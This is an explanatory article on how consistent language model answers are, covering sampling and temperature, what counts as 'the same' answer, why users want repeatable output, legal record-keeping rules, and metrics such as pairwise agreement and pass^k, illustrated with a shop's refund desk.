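# Reliability and consistency of language model answers: what users can expect, obtain and verify

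## How a language model produces an answer, and what "the same answer" can mean

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models to write replies to users' questions. If a user asks the same question again, the wording of the reply may change, and sometimes the conclusion changes too. This rarely matters in a poem, but if a shop uses a model to decide on refunds, two customers with the same case can get different treatment. How consistent the shop's answers can be depends on how the model produces text and on what the shop counts as "the same" answer.

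### One token at a time

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but one 12-word German sentence in the textbook is split into 27 tokens.

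A model's context is everything it reads before it predicts. It usually starts with standing instructions from the company running the service (the "system prompt", which for Claude runs to thousands of tokens), and it also includes the earlier conversation, any documents and the question itself. So the context differs when two people type an identical question into two different products, or when one person asks it at the start of a conversation and again at the end.

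The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

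Each chosen token therefore becomes part of the model's input for the next prediction. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the two most likely first tokens are "Yes" and "No". If the software happens to draw "No", that one draw can decide the whole reply, because the model predicts every later token from text that already contains a refusal and is likely to continue with reasons for it.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

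Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, the software divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "Yes" has a score of 2.0 and "No" has a score of 1.0, and we ignore all other tokens, then at temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.389 and exp(1.0) is 2.718, so "Yes" has probability 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731 and "No" has 0.269. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4.0 and 2.0, and the probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119. The lower temperature cuts "No" answers from about one in four to about one in eight, without changing the scores the model produces.

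The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so that setting instead means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. In principle, an identical context then produces an identical string every time, but commercial services still vary in practice, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Greedy decoding also doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct. If the model had scored "No" above "Yes", every customer with this case would get a refusal.

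Jurafsky and Martin add that greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text, which is why most applications sample instead. Users also can't always change the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists it among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

The longer a reply is, the more likely two runs are to differ. If a reply contains ten points at which two tokens compete with the odds above, two separate runs at temperature 0.5 make the same choice at any one point 79% of the time, but at all ten points only about 9% of the time. At temperature 1, they match at all ten points less than 1% of the time. Most of those choices may be between wordings such as "refund" and "money back", which no customer would care about, but the two replies are identical only if all ten choices match.

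### Reasoning the user does not see

Many current models write out intermediate working before they reply, using ordinary tokens generated in the same loop. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that users cannot see these tokens through its API (the interface through which other software sends requests), although the tokens take up room in the context and OpenAI charges for them. Anthropic hides the text by default on its Claude 5 and later models, but developers can ask for a summary. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes a mode with no fixed budget, where the amount of reasoning Claude does, if any, depends on the request.

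The visible reply continues a longer text that may differ from run to run, so two replies that both read "Approved" can follow from different working. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the reasoning tokens are removed from the conversation after each turn, while the questions and replies remain. If the customer then asks why, the model on such a system writes its explanation without the working that came before the decision.

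### What training leaves behind

The scores come from training, which has three broad steps.

1. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct token becomes more probable.
2. It does the same with a smaller collection of instructions and good responses, and so learns to imitate example answers.
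3. It produces answers that earn a reward, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may reflect people's preference between two answers, or an automatic check, as when a sum has one right result.

Training produces a set of weights, which are the model's internal numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, set by training on more than 15 trillion tokens. The weights don't contain a stored table of questions and answers. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model produces "Charles" and then "Darwin" because the weights give those tokens high probability in that context. A refund request that nobody has typed before goes through the same arithmetic, but how well training carries over to such new requests is a separate question. To find out what the model will answer, someone has to run it.

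A conversation does not change the weights either. If a customer corrects the model, the correction stays in the context only until the conversation ends.

### Four levels of sameness

Suppose a shop refunds unworn shoes within 30 days of purchase. On day 12, a customer asks to return unworn boots that cost $80. The shop sends the request to the model twice and compares the replies.

| What has to match | One reply | Another reply that matches |
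|---|---|---|
| The characters | "Approved. We will refund you $80." | "Approved. We will refund you $80." |
| The meaning | "Approved. We will refund you $80." | "Yes, you will get your $80 back." |
| The decision | "Approved. We will refund you $80." | "Approved. Send us the boots and we will refund you $80 when they arrive." |
| The decision and the reasons | "Approved: the boots are unworn and you asked within 30 days." | "It is only day 12 and you have not worn the boots, so we will refund you." |

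A program can check whether two answers match character for character, but then a single comma counts as a difference. Comparing meaning is harder because it requires judgment. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about bird flu, defines semantic repeatability as how similar in meaning the answers are when exactly the same question is asked many times. It uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a second model produces to represent what a text means. This similarity is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how similar two answers must be to count as the same. Mathematical answers are easier to compare. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

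To compare decisions, the shop reduces each reply to a label, "approve" or "refuse", and ignores the rest. It has to settle beforehand where awkward replies belong. (Does an offer of store credit count as a refund?)

The reasons for a decision matter because they also affect later decisions. Suppose one run approves the boots because they are unworn and inside the 30 days, and another approves them because the customer has shopped there for years. When a loyal customer writes in on day 45, the first reason leads to a refusal and the second to an approval.

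The same issue arises with agents, models that act by calling other programs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome on repeated runs and whether it takes a similar path. In the paper's tests, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. The order can matter even when the outcome doesn't change. For example, an auditor would object to a refund agent that sometimes pays customers before checking their identity, even if every run ends with the same refund.

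Two replies with identical text also share their visible meaning, decision and stated reasons, but replies that share any of these need not have identical text. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026), an experiment in which models drew up software designs, agreement in meaning did not lead to agreement in structure. Even when the text is identical, the hidden working may have differed, so the match is evidence only about the stated reasons.

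### Consistency, accuracy and reliability

Consistency is agreement among the answers to requests that are the same or mean the same. Its strictest form is repeatability, which means that the same request, sent again under the same settings, gets the same answer. Robustness to rewording means that the answer stays the same in substance when the request is rephrased without changing its meaning. All of these compare answers with each other, at whichever level of sameness the user has chosen, whereas accuracy is the share of answers that are correct.

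Reliability means doing what the use requires, at a stated rate and under stated conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a formal definition from software engineering, in which reliability is the probability of failure-free responses over a specified number of future tasks in a specified domain and operating environment. That probability depends heavily on the number of tasks. If each refund decision independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting 100 right in a row is about 37%.

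Rabanser and colleagues doubt that a definition of this kind fits AI agents yet. It requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that all of these are still unsettled for agents. Their argument is persuasive for an agent that works across the open web, but much less so for a refund desk, where the shop can write down its policy, sample last year's requests and record which model it uses with which settings. They use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and "consistency" only for repeated runs, so figures with the same name in different papers may measure different things.

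A model can have some of these properties without the others. In the software design experiment, Claude produced similar designs when given the same prompt repeatedly, but changed the design when the prompt was paraphrased. It also kept leaving out critical relationships, so its answers were repeatable but neither robust nor accurate. GPT's designs barely changed under repetition or paraphrase, but they contained systematic errors, so its answers were consistent but wrong. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and other versions of these models may behave differently, but it shows that these combinations are possible.

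Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models reworded versions of the same questions, using greedy decoding to eliminate sampling. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original wordings and 52.7% when they used its most common result across the wordings of each question. Yet the most common result differed from the result on the original wording for 16% of the questions. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the pattern has a general cause, which is that gains and losses cancel. If rewording a hundred refund requests changes ten decisions from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but twenty customers get a different decision.

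An accuracy figure doesn't show repeatability either. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task. Both score 60%. The shop can find out which cases the first agent fails on and send those to staff, but it can't do this with the second, which can fail on any case. They concede that the difference disappears at 100% accuracy, since an agent that always makes the right decision also makes the same decision every time.

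Robustness without repeatability is harmless, at least for the refund desk. The model approves the refund for the boots however the customer phrases the request, but it words the reply differently each time. The replies would therefore pass a test that compares decisions, though not one that compares the text character by character.

Reliability depends on the requirement, so a reliable model can have almost any mixture of the other properties. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every day would be perfectly repeatable but bad at its job. If the shop's one firm requirement is that no refund above $500 goes out without a supervisor's approval, a model that mistakenly passes half of all small claims to the supervisor can meet it every time despite its poor accuracy. A model that gets 90% of refunds right may be reliable enough to draft decisions for an employee who checks each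 one, but not nearly reliable enough to pay refunds on its own.

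## Why users ask for identical answers, and which requirement meets the need

People who ask for "the same answer every time" usually have a further purpose, which determines what has to match. A customer wants the same treatment as the last customer, while a programmer wants to reproduce an error to fix it. Of the reasons below, only debugging requires identical text, while the others require the same decision, a correct decision or a good record.

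### How common the complaint is

No study seems to measure how many users want identical text. The largest related source is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which reports interviews with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and other Claude-based programs sorted the answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of interviewees, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy. Nearly half of the lawyers described encountering it themselves.

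But the 26.7% figure doesn't measure how many users want repeatable answers, because the category covers hallucinations (statements the model has made up), inaccuracy, fake citations and the work of checking, and Anthropic gives no separate count for answers that changed from one run to the next. The interviewees were also active users who chose to accept an invitation, so people who had already given up on Claude because they couldn't rely on it are probably missing. Some of the complaints have nothing to do with variation. Identical answers would not have helped the researcher who described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

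### Habits from ordinary software

A calculator gives the same result for the same sum, and a database returns the same record for the same query. People who have used such programs for years reasonably treat a changed result as a fault. Mik (2024) writes in *Caveat Lector*, an article about language models in legal practice, that lawyers often perceive these models as knowledge bases or search engines. This is a legal scholar's observation, not a survey result, but it would explain why changed answers surprise lawyers. A lawyer who looks up a statute twice expects to find the same statute, but a language model generates a new answer each time.

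There is some direct evidence that users trust a system less when its answers change. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which participants thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. Some noticed that ChatGPT changed its answer when they asked the same or a similar question again. One participant who noticed inconsistencies rejected ChatGPT's answer on that task and said that a system that couldn't answer simple questions consistently deserved less trust.

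*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of when this habit serves users well. A user asks an agent for the same chart several times. On some runs the agent writes code to fetch the data from an online service, and on others it generates the data from memory. It may also change the visual style. A new colour scheme is an annoyance, but data generated from memory may be false, and the user can't tell by looking at the chart. The user needs every run to use the same data from the same source.

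Similarly, a customer who asks the refund desk about the returns policy on Monday and again on Friday expects to hear the same number of days for returns both times, but is unlikely to care whether the wording matches.

### Agreement mistaken for correctness

Users also want repeated answers because they take repetition as evidence. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman studied this in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), with 19 participants from a university. Each participant considered one question, first alone and then with answers from GPT-4 at temperature 1. They saw one answer in the first condition, ten in another, and ten with similar passages highlighted in a third. After each condition, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed.

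The questionnaires showed no significant overall difference between the conditions, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The interviews afterwards are more informative, especially those with people who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they would assume it was correct and wouldn't even check Google. Another inferred from ten matching answers that the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database.

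Jupiter is denser than Saturn, so trusting the answer did these two no harm, but it would have in another case from the same study. Another group got a puzzle about which of three people from different families has an elder brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother. Olive is a youngest child too, and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten GPT-4 answers that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira, though some of the eight go on to contradict themselves. Keira can't have an elder brother because she is the eldest, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

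Agreement is good evidence that an answer is right when the sources make their mistakes independently. If ten clerks each decide a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all ten will agree on the wrong answer about once in ten million cases. Ten runs of one model lack this independence because they all use the same weights. If those weights favour the wrong answer, the runs will tend to repeat it, and under greedy decoding they would in principle repeat it every time.

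Disagreement between runs is more useful, because when a question has only one right answer and ten runs split six to four, at least four of them are wrong. One participant with the logic puzzle said that a single answer invited trust but a bunch of different ones showed that the model had no idea. Greedy decoding would have removed that warning without correcting the error, and voting over several runs can also make a wrong answer more consistent.

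Still, people don't always benefit from the warning. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with an AI assistant. When the assistant was inconsistent, their average confidence in their own answers fell from 5.24 to 4.68, and their rating of its justifications fell from 5.42 to 4.20. Their accuracy did not change reliably. One participant whom Swoopes and colleagues interviewed took the differences between answers as a sign of wide knowledge.

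A user who takes repeated answers as a sign of truth needs accuracy. To measure accuracy, the shop has to compare the answers with its policy, since comparing them with each other can't reveal a mistake they all share.

### From one success to the next

Most users never send the same request twice. They see the model succeed at one task and then trust it with a similar one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to generalise in this way the human generalisation function.

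To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question x correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question, x′, and asked for a revised estimate. If b is the person's estimate and f is the model, the quantity of interest is the change:

Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from mathematics and law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used early results to pick pairs more likely to change it. They also trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

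These inferences fit people better than they fit models. In one puzzle, Alice, Bob and Claire swap positions on a soccer team, and the question is who ends up where. People who saw a correct answer to this puzzle became more confident about a nearly identical one. A person who can follow the swaps in one version can almost certainly follow them in the other, but Llama-2 70B got the first right and the second wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against the same mistaken inference, citing models that define a concept correctly but then do badly on another test of it that would be easy for anyone who understood the definition.

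Because of this, a stronger model can serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But suppose a user correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, and concludes from the second model's successes that it can do all mathematics. The user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. If the user gives the second model equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, a third of its answers will be wrong.

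They then tested eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched what each model got right:

ℓ = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate, and α is the weight on cases the model gets wrong. With equal weights, which suit a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392. That gap is small, and the estimates in this part came from the BERT model of human judgments, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the judgments. The tests also used models available in 2024, and today's are far more capable.

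Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed by task, but people carried over part of their estimate of it from one task to the next. If their estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task they moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Experience may not fix this, since *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found no evidence that experienced users predicted an AI's choices any better than others did.

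In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five staged errors, and then bid for the chance to use it. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. As expected, average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25). The researchers suggest that people can tolerate an odd pattern of failure if they can learn it.

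Both experiments used scripted successes and failures, so they don't show how often a 2026 model fails right next to a success. They do suggest that refund staff would benefit from a rule they can apply to new requests, such as "The model handles shoes well but gets gift cards wrong." A guarantee of identical text for requests they have already sent is not much use, because their next requests will be different.

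Explaining the technology to the staff may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. Those who had watched a video on how the system works found it easier to use than those who had only learned how to operate it, but tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. This is one modest experiment, and its eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite.

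### Equal treatment of like cases

If two customers each return the same model of boots, unworn, on day 12 and only one gets a refund, the other has a fair complaint. Of the reasons for wanting consistency, fairness is the one that most makes it matter in its own right, because it applies even when nobody can say which decision is correct. Mik notes that many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer, and quotes Chief Justice John Roberts of the US Supreme Court, who contrasts legal decisions with line calls in tennis, where the ball either hit the line or didn't.

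Refund policies have grey areas too. For example, it may be unclear whether the boots count as "unworn" if a customer wore them once, indoors, to see if they fit. The shop could defend approving or refusing the refund, so neither would count as an error in an accuracy test. But the shop can't easily defend approving one customer's refund and refusing another's in the same situation.

Equal odds are a reasonable way to give out the last concert ticket, but not to decide refunds, because every customer who meets the terms of a refund policy is entitled to a refund.

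If a model approves a particular case on 95% of runs, two customers with that case will get different decisions 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). To bring that rate below 1%, the model has to make the same decision on about 99.5% of runs.

Even perfect repeatability would not be enough, because customers word their requests differently. The shop therefore has to decide which facts are relevant, such as the date of purchase but not the customer's spelling, and then compare the answers to requests that match on those facts. The reasons given for the answers need to match as well, because they apply to later cases too.

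### Records and the legal wording

When a customer disputes a refusal six months later, the shop has to show what it decided and why. It can do this with a stored copy of the context, the reply, the model version and the settings. Running the request again can't establish this, even on a repeatable system, because the provider may have since replaced the model. Record-keeping is also a legal requirement in some settings. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, and the US rules on electronic records in 21 CFR Part 11 call for time-stamped audit trails.

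Some auditors also repeat a sample of decisions to see whether the procedure works. They need the model to reach the same decision each time, which doesn't always happen with legal questions and regulatory documents, as the next section reports.

Article 15 of the AI Act can look like a demand for identical answers. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Consistency here applies to those three properties, so a fall in accuracy from 95% in January to 80% in June would be a problem, but varied phrasing alone would not. The article also requires resilience against "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which might well cover a system that reaches opposite decisions on the same case, but it doesn't specify how often two runs must agree.

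These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring but not an ordinary refund desk.

The American provision, 21 CFR 11.10(a), covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules. It requires them to validate their systems to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance", along with the ability to detect invalid or altered records. A company therefore has to state the performance it intends and show that its system delivers it. If a drug company uses a model to copy doses out of clinical reports, the intended performance is presumably the right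 dose every time, and the sentence around the dose can vary. The rule doesn't require identical text unless the company's own specification does.

### Debugging and testing a change

Suppose the refund model once promised a customer $800 for $80 boots. The developer wants to reproduce the mistake, look at what led to it, and check that a fix works. If the same request reliably produces the same tokens, one run is enough to reproduce the mistake. If the mistake appears at random on 5% of runs, the developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After the fix, the developer would need 59 runs in a row without the mistake to rule out a 5% failure rate with the same confidence.

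Identical text is therefore valuable here, but only in the developer's test environment. It is also harder to get from agents. Bansal and colleagues note that an agent can take different steps from run to run, even at temperature zero, because its environment changes. To reproduce a run, a developer has to freeze the environment too, for example by replaying stored copies of the web pages and database records the agent read.

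Inconsistent answers also make it hard to test a change to the instructions. Someone who adds a sentence and gets a better answer can't tell whether the sentence helped or the answer was better by chance. Bansal and colleagues argue that inconsistent behaviour leaves users unsure how to steer an agent.

The same thing happens with larger tests. If the shop tries new instructions on 100 stored cases, the number of correct decisions might rise from 90 to 93. But if the model has a 90% chance of getting each case right on each run, two tests with the *old* instructions would differ by three or more cases over half the time. The shop could make the runs repeatable, so that any difference on those 100 cases would come from the new instructions. Or it could leave the randomness in, repeat both tests several times and compare the averages. The second approach takes more runs, but it doesn't require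 identical text, and it tests the system as customers will use it.

### Where variation is wanted, and what to ask for elsewhere

Someone who asks for ten names for a new shoe doesn't want the same name ten times. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for cases where the user wants options to choose from. In the study by Swoopes and colleagues, people who had asked for advice on work-life balance also welcomed disagreement between answers more than the other participants did. One said that with several answers they could always find something they approved of, but another was bothered that the answers conflicted on whether working hours should be strict or flexible. Only four people got this question, so this is weak evidence at best.

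When a user asks for several drafts, the facts should stay the same while the wording varies. A shop that asks for five versions of an email about its 30-day returns policy wants five different openings, but every version must give the 30-day limit, because a wrong figure could make customers a false promise.

The table restates each reason as a requirement the refund desk could test. The rates are examples. A shop would set its own based on what a mistake costs, and a hospital would need stricter ones.

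| Reason for wanting sameness | What to compare | Between which requests | Example rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits from ordinary software | The decision and the stated facts, such as the number of days | The same question, asked again later | Agreement on 99 of 100 repeats |
| Repetition read as truth | Each decision with the correct one under the policy | A sample of real requests that staff have already decided | 98% correct |
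| Trust carried from one success to the next | Each decision with the correct one, counted separately for each product and type of claim | New requests similar to those that went well | 98% correct for each type, with staff handling any type that falls short |
| Equal treatment | The decision and the reasons | Requests from different customers with the same relevant facts | Different decisions in fewer than 1 in 100 pairs |
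| Audit and record keeping | The stored record with what the customer received | Every request | 100% |
| Debugging | The text, token by token | The same full context, model version and settings, in a test environment | Every run |
| Telling a change from chance | The share of correct decisions | The same stored cases, run several times before and after the change | A difference larger than chance alone would usually produce |
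| Drafting and brainstorming | Facts, prices and promises only | Drafts written from the same instructions | Facts match every time, wording free to vary |

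## Measuring whether the same request gets the same answer

A target such as "agreement on 99 of 100 repeats" is only useful if the shop can check it. To do so, the shop sends the same request many times and compares the replies. The result depends heavily on which requests it repeats, over what period, and what it counts as a difference. Published results differ partly because studies use different counting methods.

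### Running the test

The shop is testing a deployment, meaning a particular model reached through a particular service with particular settings. It should save the whole context, including the system prompt and any documents, and send exactly the same characters each time in a new conversation. It should also record the model version, the service, the temperature, the amount of reasoning and the maximum reply length. Some services reject a setting, and others accept it but ignore it, so the shop should record both the settings it requested and what the service did with each one.

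Ten runs within one minute can't show the effect of later changes in a provider's traffic and software, so it is better to spread them over several hours and at least two days. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent each of 70 prompts five times on one day and five times on the next, and some answers changed only between the two days.

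Before looking at any results, the shop chooses which field has to match across repeated answers, such as the decision, the stated facts or the full text. It can store all of them, but if it chooses after seeing the results, it will be tempted to report whichever field varied least.

It also needs a rule for calls that go wrong. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026), a benchmark of tasks for particle physics software, repeats calls that fail because of a server error or a timeout, but keeps completed replies that are malformed and scores them as failures. The shop could use the same rule, but it should also report how many calls failed, since server failures also leave customers without an answer.

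Finally, the shop should report results for each request as well as the average. Suppose 100 requests have an average agreement of 98%. The answers to every request might vary occasionally, or 96 requests might always get the same answer while the other four get each of two answers about half the time. In the second case, the shop can find those four and send similar requests to staff.

### Three ways to score the repeats

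Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that match. Five runs of one request make ten pairs. If four runs approve the refund and one refuses it, six of the ten pairs match, so the agreement is 0.6. The measure works for any field, and its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs.

Many studies count the requests on which *any* run differed, and that number tends to rise with more runs. If a model refuses a particular refund request 5% of the time, five runs have a 23% chance of including a disagreement, and twenty runs have a 64% chance. So a study with twenty runs per request will find inconsistent answers to more requests than a study with five, even if the models are equally consistent.

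The other two measures apply when each run either succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues define the outcome consistency of a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Over a large number of runs it equals twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so it carries the same information on a scale where coin tossing scores zero.

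Outcome consistency depends only on whether each reply succeeds or fails. Singh and Vempati sent one prompt 100 times to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model. All 100 replies failed under the scoring rules then in use, so the outcome consistency was a perfect 1. But by the researchers' main count, 58 replies left out some of the requested physics or got it wrong, while the other 42 had only errors of format or syntax.

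The last measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the value for one task is p to the power k. Rabanser and colleagues credit this measure to Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten pieces of generated code and keep one that works, while pass^k suits the refund desk, where each customer gets the first answer generated.

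Suppose system A solves each of ten tasks on 90% of runs, while system B always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise agreement on success or failure | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | above 0.9999 | 0.90 |

System A has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. System B has an outcome consistency of 1 on all ten tasks, including the one it always fails. Its pass^8 is 1 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, which averages to 0.90.

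The shop would probably prefer B, whose failures it can learn to avoid, and the programmer would prefer A.

### What five runs can hide

Running each task only five times makes an erratic system look steadier than it is. Consider a system that succeeds or fails by coin toss, so that its true outcome consistency is 0. Five tosses can come out in 32 equally likely ways. In two of them all five results match, and the score is 1. Ten split four to one, which scores 0.36, and twenty split three to two, which scores 0.04. The average is

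(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

With K runs per task, a coin-tossing system scores 1/K on average, which falls to 0.05 with twenty runs. The formula (KS − 1)/(K − 1) removes this excess from an average score S.

An early version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper had the opposite problem. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded about half the time. After four readers pointed out the mistake, the team adopted the (2p − 1)² formula. They wanted to describe the runs they had observed rather than estimate the results of further runs, so the new scores still contain the small-sample excess. Outcome consistency figures from the preprint aren't comparable with the current ones.

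### Demanding a higher success rate

With pass^k, the user demands several successes in a row. The user can instead demand a higher success rate on each attempt. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

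Suppose a hypothetical agent completes 95% of five-minute tasks, 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour, but its 80% horizon is only fifteen minutes, so raising the required success rate shortens the horizon by three quarters. A manager who relies on the one-hour figure and gives the agent one-hour tasks should expect to redo about half of them.

Neither horizon measures repeatability. An 80% success rate on fifteen-minute tasks may mean that the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, in which case pass^8 is 0.17. It may also mean that the agent always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest, in which case pass^8 is 0.80.

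### Fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki's study is the most detailed recent test of identical requests to commercial models. Each prompt contained public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on blood glucose meters and one requirement from the agency's guidance. The model had to choose a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), explain the choice, and quote passages as evidence. The prompts ranged from about 12,000 to 500,000 characters.

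Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through the maker's own API and a cloud platform, for a total of 14 deployments. Suzuki set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed wherever the service accepted these settings, but eight deployments rejected temperature zero, and Google's four ignore it, according to the company's documentation. Only the two Claude Haiku 4.5 deployments ran at temperature zero.

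No deployment returned identical output for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label over the two days. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which each field differed in at least one of the five runs on the first day. In each cell, the first number is for the maker's own API and the second is for the cloud platform.

| Model | Label | Cited passages | Full output |
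|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |

The cited passages varied more than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's API, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. Suzuki counted two passages as the same if they overlapped by even one character, so 23 is a low estimate. An expert who checks the model's work by reading the cited passages may well reach a different view depending on which ones the model quoted.

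In one case, a study had to include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. One run of Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied", citing a study that used ten meters. Another answered "Not satisfied", citing a different study in the same document, where the testers took only two measurements with each meter. The other three runs answered "Cannot determine".

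Most of the label changes were milder than that. Across the deployments, the label changed in a total of 101 cases on the first day, and in 81 of them at least one answer was "Cannot determine". On a refund desk, the equivalent would often be a model that sometimes approves a refund and sometimes passes the request to staff. That still treats customers unequally, but it does less damage than approving one customer's refund and refusing the next.

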